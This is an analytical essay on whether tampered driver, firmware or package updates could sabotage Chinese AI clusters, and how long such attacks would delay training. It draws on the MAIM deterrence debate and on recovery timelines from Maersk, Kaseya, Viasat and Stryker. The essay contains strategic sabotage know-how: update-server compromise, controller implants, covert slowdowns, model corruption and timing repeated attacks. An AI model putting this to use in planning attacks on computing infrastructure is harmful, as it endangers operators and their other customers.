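Smuggled servers may contain less Chinese code. Epoch AI reports that American prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to a company that sent them on to China. If the accusation is true, an American company probably wrote the controller firmware in those servers.

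A cluster built entirely by Huawei could have almost no Western update channel, because Huawei makes AI chips, servers and network switches and developed its own version of Linux. Clusters with chips from smaller Chinese companies are harder to judge, because their servers may have main processors from Intel or AMD, which need their own firmware.

Open-source packages probably reach all of these clusters. Chinese and American developers use many of the same public libraries, and a Chinese server that mirrors a library would pass on a malicious release if it updated before anyone noticed. No government controls this channel, and a tampered package would also reach developers in the attacker's own country.

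When a Chinese customer rents computing capacity from a foreign operator, the operator installs the drivers and firmware, and the customer mainly controls the programs it runs on top. The biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving the American company Oracle and ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That reason is weak, since the chips in a training run, which need fast connections to each other, would all be in the same building. A reader of the article suggested a better reason, that Chinese rules restrict sending users' data abroad.

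The US government has simpler ways to reduce this capacity than sabotage. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Earlier that month, NVIDIA had reportedly begun requiring foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Tampering with an update would be much riskier, because it would also hit the data centre's other customers and would do so in a third country.

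### Having code in a cluster and being able to change it

A cluster can run a vendor's code for years without the vendor having any way to reach the cluster. Suppose an operator in Shenzhen has 10,000 H20 chips. An engineer downloads a new driver from NVIDIA's website, tests it on a few servers and copies it to a storage server on the operator's own network, and the other machines install it from there. None of the chips connects to NVIDIA, so NVIDIA has no live connection through which to send a command and may not even know which version the cluster runs.

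An intruder in NVIDIA's build system could still get malicious code into that cluster if the engineer chose a tampered version. But the intruder could not control when this happened or find out whether it had. The same driver would go to American companies, unless the intruder sent Chinese customers a different file, as the Notepad++ attackers did to the users they targeted. A Chinese operator could detect the switch by downloading another copy through a foreign address and comparing the two.

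It isn't public how many Chinese operators work this way. Some may let their machines fetch updates directly from the internet because it is easier, or give a foreign vendor's engineers remote access when something breaks. Either would give the vendor, or an intruder using its systems, a much faster route into those machines.

Owners of smuggled chips have less contact with the vendor. ChinaTalk says NVIDIA would not service large clusters of them, so NVIDIA's engineers are unlikely to have access to those clusters. The owners can presumably still download drivers from public websites, but may find it harder to get firmware that NVIDIA or the server maker gives only to registered customers.

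An operator who distrusts American updates can stop installing them. This keeps out tampered updates, but it also leaves the firmware with flaws that researchers have already published and that any intruder on the management network could use. A government that wanted to enter a smuggled or neglected cluster might find these flaws more useful than access to the vendor's build system.

### What the CrowdStrike outage showed about reach

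A faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike showed how far one vendor's updates can reach. On 19 July 2024 it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to The Straits Times, and airports, banks and hospitals in many countries had problems.

The 2024 Microsoft outage barely affected China. NBC Chicago's *Here’s why China was largely unaffected by Friday’s IT outage* (2024) quotes Gao Feng, a research director at the consultancy Gartner, as saying that there was almost no effect on public life and that only some foreign companies in China had trouble. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft outage leaves China largely untouched as tech self-sufficiency campaign pays off* (2024) reported that luxury hotels were also affected, but that airlines and banks were mostly fine.

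The best explanation is that CrowdStrike had very few customers in China. Li Xiaodong, vice-chairman of the Internet Society of China, told The Straits Times so at the time, and CrowdStrike later said it did not sell into China at all. Part of the reason, according to a comment that NBC Chicago quoted, is that many of the threats CrowdStrike protects against come from China.

Commentators also credited China's efforts to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Slashdot's *One Nation Mostly Unaffected by the Crowdstrike Outage* (2024) quotes a security expert who pointed out that a local partner, 21Vianet, runs Microsoft's services in China separately from those elsewhere. That separation could matter in an attack on Microsoft's cloud, but it explains little about this outage, because CrowdStrike sent the faulty file itself. China's many Windows computers kept working because they did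 not have CrowdStrike's program installed. A faulty Windows update might have disrupted them.

The outage is therefore weak evidence about NVIDIA. CrowdStrike could change the code on its customers' computers almost at once, but it had hardly any customers in China. China has hundreds of thousands of recent NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA normally has to wait for operators to install its updates. An attacker who wanted to disable Chinese clusters quickly would need a product that was both common in those clusters and updated automatically, and there is no public evidence that one exists.

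### An attack through a Chinese product

Chinese update systems can be compromised too. On 18 December 2024, China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, accused American intelligence of two attacks on Chinese organisations. The South China Morning Post describes CNCERT as a non-governmental body, though state media carried its statement widely.

One alleged victim was an institute that designs and studies advanced materials. According to Global Times' *Two investigative reports show recent cyberattacks on Chinese tech firms* (2025), the attackers got in through a Chinese-made program for managing and protecting documents, and used its update server to send malware to the institute's computers.

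CNCERT published more details a month later. CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* (2025), an English version from the state broadcaster, gives this sequence:

- On 19 August 2024 the attackers exploited a flaw in the document system and stole an administrator's password.
- On 21 August they logged in and installed two malicious programs, which ran only in memory and left nothing on the disk.
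- On 6, 8 and 16 November they used the upgrade function to install malware on 276 personal computers. It searched for files containing chosen keywords, with a different set of keywords each time.
- They copied out 4.98 gigabytes of files in total.

The published evidence for American involvement is weak. CNCERT said that most of the activity took place between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Beijing time, on weekdays and outside major American holidays. Those hours match the working day on the American east coast, but also in Canada and much of Latin America, and an attacker can choose to work at misleading times. According to CNCERT's own timeline, the attackers also installed the first malicious programs outside those hours, at noon in Beijing, which was midnight in Washington.

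The technical clues are no stronger. The attackers hid behind rented internet addresses in countries including Germany and Romania, and their backdoor was a widely used open-source program. CGTN's version includes some of the addresses but no malware samples or file hashes that outside researchers could compare with known American tools. China also had a political reason to publish when it did. CyberScoop noted that American officials were then publicly blaming China for a major attack on telephone companies.

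An American operation is still plausible, since a materials institute is an ordinary target for an intelligence agency. But the description of the attack depends on CNCERT's word, and the attribution to the United States depends on it even more.

If the technical account is accurate, choosing a Chinese supplier did not protect the institute. The attackers took over a server inside the institute that its computers already accepted new programs from, so they did not need access to the supplier's build system. The first malicious upgrade came 11 weeks after the first break-in, compared with 14 months at SolarWinds. There is no suggestion that the supplier's other customers received malicious upgrades.

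A Chinese AI cluster with only domestic hardware would probably have a similar update server, and an intruder who reached it could affect the whole cluster without compromising a Western vendor. But the computers compromised at the materials institute were office machines, not part of an AI cluster. A cluster operator may protect its update server better or keep it off the internet.

### What Beijing has done about it

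China's government has concentrated on replacing foreign suppliers. Its most public accusation concerned NVIDIA's H20 chip, which by ChinaTalk's count makes up nearly half of the foreign computing power Chinese companies have bought legally. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, CTV News reported. Washington had allowed NVIDIA to resume selling it about two weeks earlier.

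The regulator pointed to proposals by American lawmakers to put tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had called NVIDIA's technology mature for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Neither point is evidence that the H20 contained such a feature. If anything, the proposals suggest that the lawmakers thought exported chips lacked tracking.

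NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and nobody has published a technical finding that contradicts this. But the denial covers only the chips as NVIDIA designed them. An intruder who tampered with a driver or firmware update would not need a built-in backdoor, so Chinese operators would have reason to check every update even if they accepted the denial.

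Later in 2025 Chinese officials went further. Free Malaysia Today reported that, according to two Reuters sources, new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Most data centres in China have received some state money, so the rule could be very broad. But the sources did not know whether it applied to the whole country, and it seems not to cover finished data centres.

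Security software came next. In January 2026 Reuters reported that China had told companies to stop using products from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including VMware, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the order, according to The Star's *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026). Lee's *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* gives a mid-2026 deadline, based on a government directive that Bloomberg had seen. In the directive, the government accused the firms of ties to intelligence agencies but gave no evidence.

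The order makes sense even without that evidence, because security products have wide access to the networks they protect. The United States used similar reasoning when it banned sales of Kaspersky's products in 2024. For AI clusters, the most relevant vendors are probably Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, whose firewalls can sit between a cluster and the internet, and VMware, whose software runs many servers.

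But the ban may also make some attacks harder to find. It covers SentinelOne, Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Rapid7, which helped to detect or investigate the attacks on 3CX, SolarWinds and Notepad++. The immediate loss is probably small, because SentinelOne and CrowdStrike did not sell in China. Chinese companies can turn to domestic suppliers such as 360 and Neusoft, but those products also need updates and wide access.

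The software ban is part of a longer programme known as Xinchuang. According to Tom's Hardware, the programme aims for state-owned companies and government offices to replace all their foreign software by 2027. That target does not obviously cover private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which own or rent much of China's AI computing.

### Why American chips keep arriving

China cannot yet make enough powerful chips to do without NVIDIA. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough fast memory. Beijing has therefore made exceptions. In July 2026, officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of NVIDIA's H200s to train models but should prioritize Chinese chips for running them.

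By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and smaller numbers had arrived through intermediaries. NVIDIA then stopped supplying the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, but had no plans to sell more. NVIDIA did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

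The American and Chinese governments are both reducing the number of Chinese machines that an American update could reach, though for different reasons. Jensen Huang, who led NVIDIA until November 2026, argued that keeping China's AI industry dependent on American hardware served American interests. If Washington wanted to keep the option of sabotage through a vendor, its own export controls would gradually weaken that option.

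That may take years, because orders for weaker chips remain large. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. That is over four times the number of AI chips NVIDIA shipped in China in the first half of 2026. If the cards arrive, far more Chinese servers will need NVIDIA's drivers, even as NVIDIA's share of the computing power falls.

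## How long would such an attack delay an AI project?

A destructive attack through one of these channels would probably stop a large AI cluster for about one to five weeks, if the operator still had a recent copy of its model and did not have to replace much hardware. No public case provides a direct measurement, so this estimate is based on simple arithmetic and on how long other victims took to recover. The length of the delay matters because some strategists want states to restrain rival AI projects by threatening sabotage.

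### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect any state that gets close to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to alarm its rivals, because that state might use the AI to dominate them or might lose control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to race.

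The case for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on the "relative ease" of sabotaging AI projects, but its chapter on deterrence does not estimate how long any attack would delay one. The chapter describes a series of increasingly serious actions: spying, covert attacks that degrade a training run or make chips fail more often, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical strikes, and wider hostilities. It recommends that states develop more cyberattacks so that they can avoid physical strikes. It also argues that cyberattacks are easy to hide, because training runs vary unpredictably even when nobody interferes.

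In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. A company could rebuild a damaged data centre or move the training to another one, and it may depend less on any single site as it learns to spread training across several. They also question whether a state would carry out the threat. In 2018 the United States suggested that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so the state would be taking a large risk for an attack that might not work.

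In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept a more modest goal than stopping a project for good. Sabotage could slow the project, signal that worse would follow, and force the rival to spend money and time on security instead of research. They add that the threat works even if the victim can't prove who attacked, because the aim is to disrupt the project, not to retaliate.

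This reasonably answers the objection about attribution, but it conflicts with using the attack to send a signal. The victim receives no warning if it mistakes the sabotage for a software bug, and a misleading one if it blames the wrong country. An attacker who wants to be understood has to give up some secrecy, and even then the victim may mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one.

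The modest goal also makes the length of the delay more important. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argue that a state gains little by giving in, because halting its own project would set it back about as much as sabotage would. If an attack delays the project by only two weeks, halting would set the state back far more, and a determined state would carry on and accept the attack.

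Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about AI that carries out AI research entirely by itself. They expect such AI to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take only days or weeks. In that case, only a state that already had access to the cluster could respond in time, but a two-week stoppage would matter much more.

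### How long other victims took to recover

Maersk lost 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers to NotPetya. Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* (2019) reports the recovery timeline that Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, gave in a talk. In the first three days, Maersk designed a clean version of Windows and found an undamaged copy of its directory, the database that controls who can log in to what. By the ninth day, it had rebuilt the directory and set up 2,000 laptops. It restored all global applications within two weeks and all laptops within four.

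Other accounts disagree, partly because they count different things. Idaho National Laboratory gives 13 days for the global applications and several weeks for everything else, which fits Banks's timeline. Maersk's chairman said the company had installed 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. That is hard to reconcile with 2,000 laptops by day nine. In 2025 Banks said it had taken three months to bring the whole business back online, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). He also doubled his earlier estimate of the cost to $700 million in that talk, so he may have been counting more of the aftermath.

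Maersk was also lucky. A power cut in Lagos had taken one directory server offline, so the wiper never reached it, and the company flew the hard drive out. Banks thought this saved up to four weeks, so without it the global applications might have taken six weeks to restore instead of two. Another Maersk executive called the Lagos copy the only reason the company could recover at all, according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. The wiper had also left the storage network intact, so Maersk still had backups, although the index to them was on an infected server.

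Maersk also had 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM helping, by Banks's count. Deloitte puts its own team at just over 130, so Banks's figure may include staff in local offices who only helped copy and install the new software. The chairman said a rebuild of this size would normally take at least six months, CIO Dive reported.

Many of Kaseya's customers lost service because the company switched off its hosted VSA servers as a precaution on 2 July 2021. It had no evidence that the attackers had compromised any customer who used those servers, according to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021). Kaseya began restoring the service on 6 July but postponed the work until 11 July, according to ChannelE2E's *Kaseya Investigates Potential RMM Cyberattack* (2021). All of these customers had service again by 12 July, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Supply chain enabled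 ransomware activity affecting multiple managed service providers* (2021). Customers with their own VSA servers received a patch on 11 July and had to install it themselves. Businesses with encrypted files had to rely on backups or wait until at least 21 July, when Kaseya obtained the decryption key.

Viasat stabilised most of its network within hours and the rest within several days, according to Via Satellite's *Viasat Details KA-SAT Cyberattack That Affected Thousands of Modems in Ukraine* (2022). But after five weeks it was still sending replacement modems to distributors. A Viasat official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that some distributors had left modems in their warehouses.

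Stryker said on 13 March 2026, two days after the attack, that it believed the incident was contained. It had not yet found the intruder's malicious file, so the statement may have been premature. On 15 March its sales staff were still taking orders by hand where they could. By the end of March it had restored electronic ordering and most factories, according to TechCentral.ie's *Stryker restores most manufacturing after cyberattack* (2026). MassDevice (2026) reports that on 9 April the company declared its whole manufacturing network operational. The interruption was long enough to materially affect its first-quarter earnings, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

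| Victim | First major recovery | Later recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk | Global applications, about 2 weeks | All laptops, 4 weeks; whole business, 3 months |
| Kaseya's hosted customers | Service restored, 10 days | |
| Viasat | Network stable, several days | Modems, more than 5 weeks |
| Stryker | Ordering and most factories, within 3 weeks | All factories, within 29 days |

These companies had reasons to present their recoveries as quick, and none of them was running an AI cluster. A cluster should be easier to repair in some ways, because its servers are nearly identical and in one place. Maersk's computers were in offices and ports in over 120 countries, and Viasat's modems were in customers' homes.

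### An illustration with 100,000 chips

The delay to a training run has three main parts: the time to contain the attack, to clean the machines, and to redo the work lost since the last usable copy of the model. Operators save copies regularly during training so they can resume after a fault.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each of its 12,500 servers. If a technician needs half an hour for each server, the work takes 6,250 hours. A hundred technicians working eight hours a day would finish in about 7.8 days. If containment takes three days and the last good copy is half a day old, the total delay is about 11 days.

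All these inputs are invented, so the estimated delay is less useful than knowing which inputs affect it most. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption changed | Contain (days) | Clean or repair (days) | Lost work (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Three shifts of 100 technicians | 3 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Nine days before large-scale cleaning starts | 9 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 17 |
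| Two hours per server | 3 | 31.3 | 0.5 | 35 |
| Last usable copy is 30 days old | 3 | 7.8 | 30 | 41 |
| Every server needs a new main board, and 100 arrive a day | 3 | 125 | 0.5 | 129 |

The nine-day figure comes from Maersk, which set up only 2,000 laptops in the first nine days, then about 47,000 in the next 19, or nearly 2,500 a day. Most of the early delay came from working out what had happened and building a clean system to install. An AI company that had already practised a full reinstallation could skip some of that work.

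Half an hour per server could be too high or too low. Operators can normally reinstall many servers at once over the network and might finish in a day or two. But if the attackers had put an implant in the management controllers, operators couldn't trust those controllers to install clean software. The iLOBleed implant, for example, faked firmware upgrades. Technicians might then have to open each server and rewrite its chips directly, which could easily take two hours per server.

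Replacing boards takes longest, because it depends on how fast the supplier can deliver them. If only a tenth of the servers needed new boards, the operator could restart the run without those servers and lose very little. If all 12,500 did, replacing the boards at 100 a day would take four months, but the run would lose about 66 days if the operator put servers back to work as they were repaired. Viasat shipped an average of more than 800 modems a day, but modems are cheap consumer products. Specialised server boards could arrive faster or slower than the table assumes, depending on how many the maker had in stock and whether other damaged clusters needed them too.

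Of these assumptions, the age of the last usable copy is the easiest for operators to control. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019), Banks warned that companies should expect attackers to hit any backup connected to the network. An operator who saved a new copy of the model offline every day would lose about a day's work at most, even if the attackers erased everything else. Without a surviving copy, the operator would have to restart the training run from the beginning.

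The company could also move the run to another cluster, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest. It would then lose only the time needed to contain the attack, copy the model and redo the lost work, though the second cluster's own work would have to wait. Moving the run would not help if the tampered update had reached both clusters. Even an undamaged cluster might have to stop while its operator checked it, as Kaseya's hosted servers did for ten days.

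Stopping a cluster does not necessarily delay the whole project for as long as the cluster is down. Researchers can keep analysing earlier results and preparing data, and the rest of the project may not depend on the interrupted run.

### Slowing a run without stopping it

Covert sabotage could cause a similar delay without requiring any recovery. If attackers made chips fail slightly more often, so that a 90-day run went 10% slower, the run would take 100 days. That ten-day delay is about as long as the one in the first row of the table, and the operator might blame faulty hardware.

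Corrupting the model itself could cause a longer delay, because an operator that discovered the problem only at the end of the run might have to repeat all 90 days. None of the attacks on Maersk, Kaseya's customers, Viasat or Stryker worked this way, so their recovery times don't show how often it would succeed. Operators also test models during training, and those tests would likely reveal damage serious enough to ruin a model. Any damage they missed might be too slight to delay the project.

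### Would repeated attacks add up?

A state would need more than 30 successful attacks to delay a project by a year if each caused 11 days of delay, or about 11 attacks if each caused 35 days. Either would be very difficult, because after each attack the victim learns how the intruders got in and starts a search that may uncover their other access.

If each attack caused half as much delay as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first delay, or about 23 days, however many attacks followed. If each caused 80% as much, the limit would be five times the first delay, or about eight weeks.

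Maersk's experience is some evidence that victims become harder to damage after an attack. After NotPetya, Maersk installed a system that automatically disconnects suspicious machines. When the related BadRabbit malware later infected an employee's computer in Russia, it affected no other device on the network, according to Computer Weekly. BadRabbit was less aggressive than NotPetya, so this was an easier test. By Banks's guess, stricter limits on administrators' rights would have reduced NotPetya's damage from 55,000 machines to 400 or 500.

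However, victims don't always close the route. M.E.Doc's customers suffered two destructive attacks through the same updater within six weeks, and LiteLLM released malicious versions in both March and October 2026. AI tools are also making new flaws easier to find. A state that had prepared several independent routes could use them one after another, perhaps saving the best for the final weeks of an important run. But the SolarWinds attackers took more than a year to prepare a single build-system compromise. Maschmeyer's trade-off also applies each time, so an attacker who hurries to replace a lost route does less damage or has less control.

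The slowdown from stricter security, which Hendrycks and Khoja point out, could matter more than the attacks themselves. If stricter security slowed a project by 5% for two years, the project would lose about 36 days, more than it would from three of the 11-day attacks. The threat of sabotage alone might cause this delay. This kind of delay has a limit too, because once the new defences are working, the rival has less to fear from the next attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to harden their largest data centres against sabotage, but a government whose cluster had just spent a month offline would be hard to persuade.
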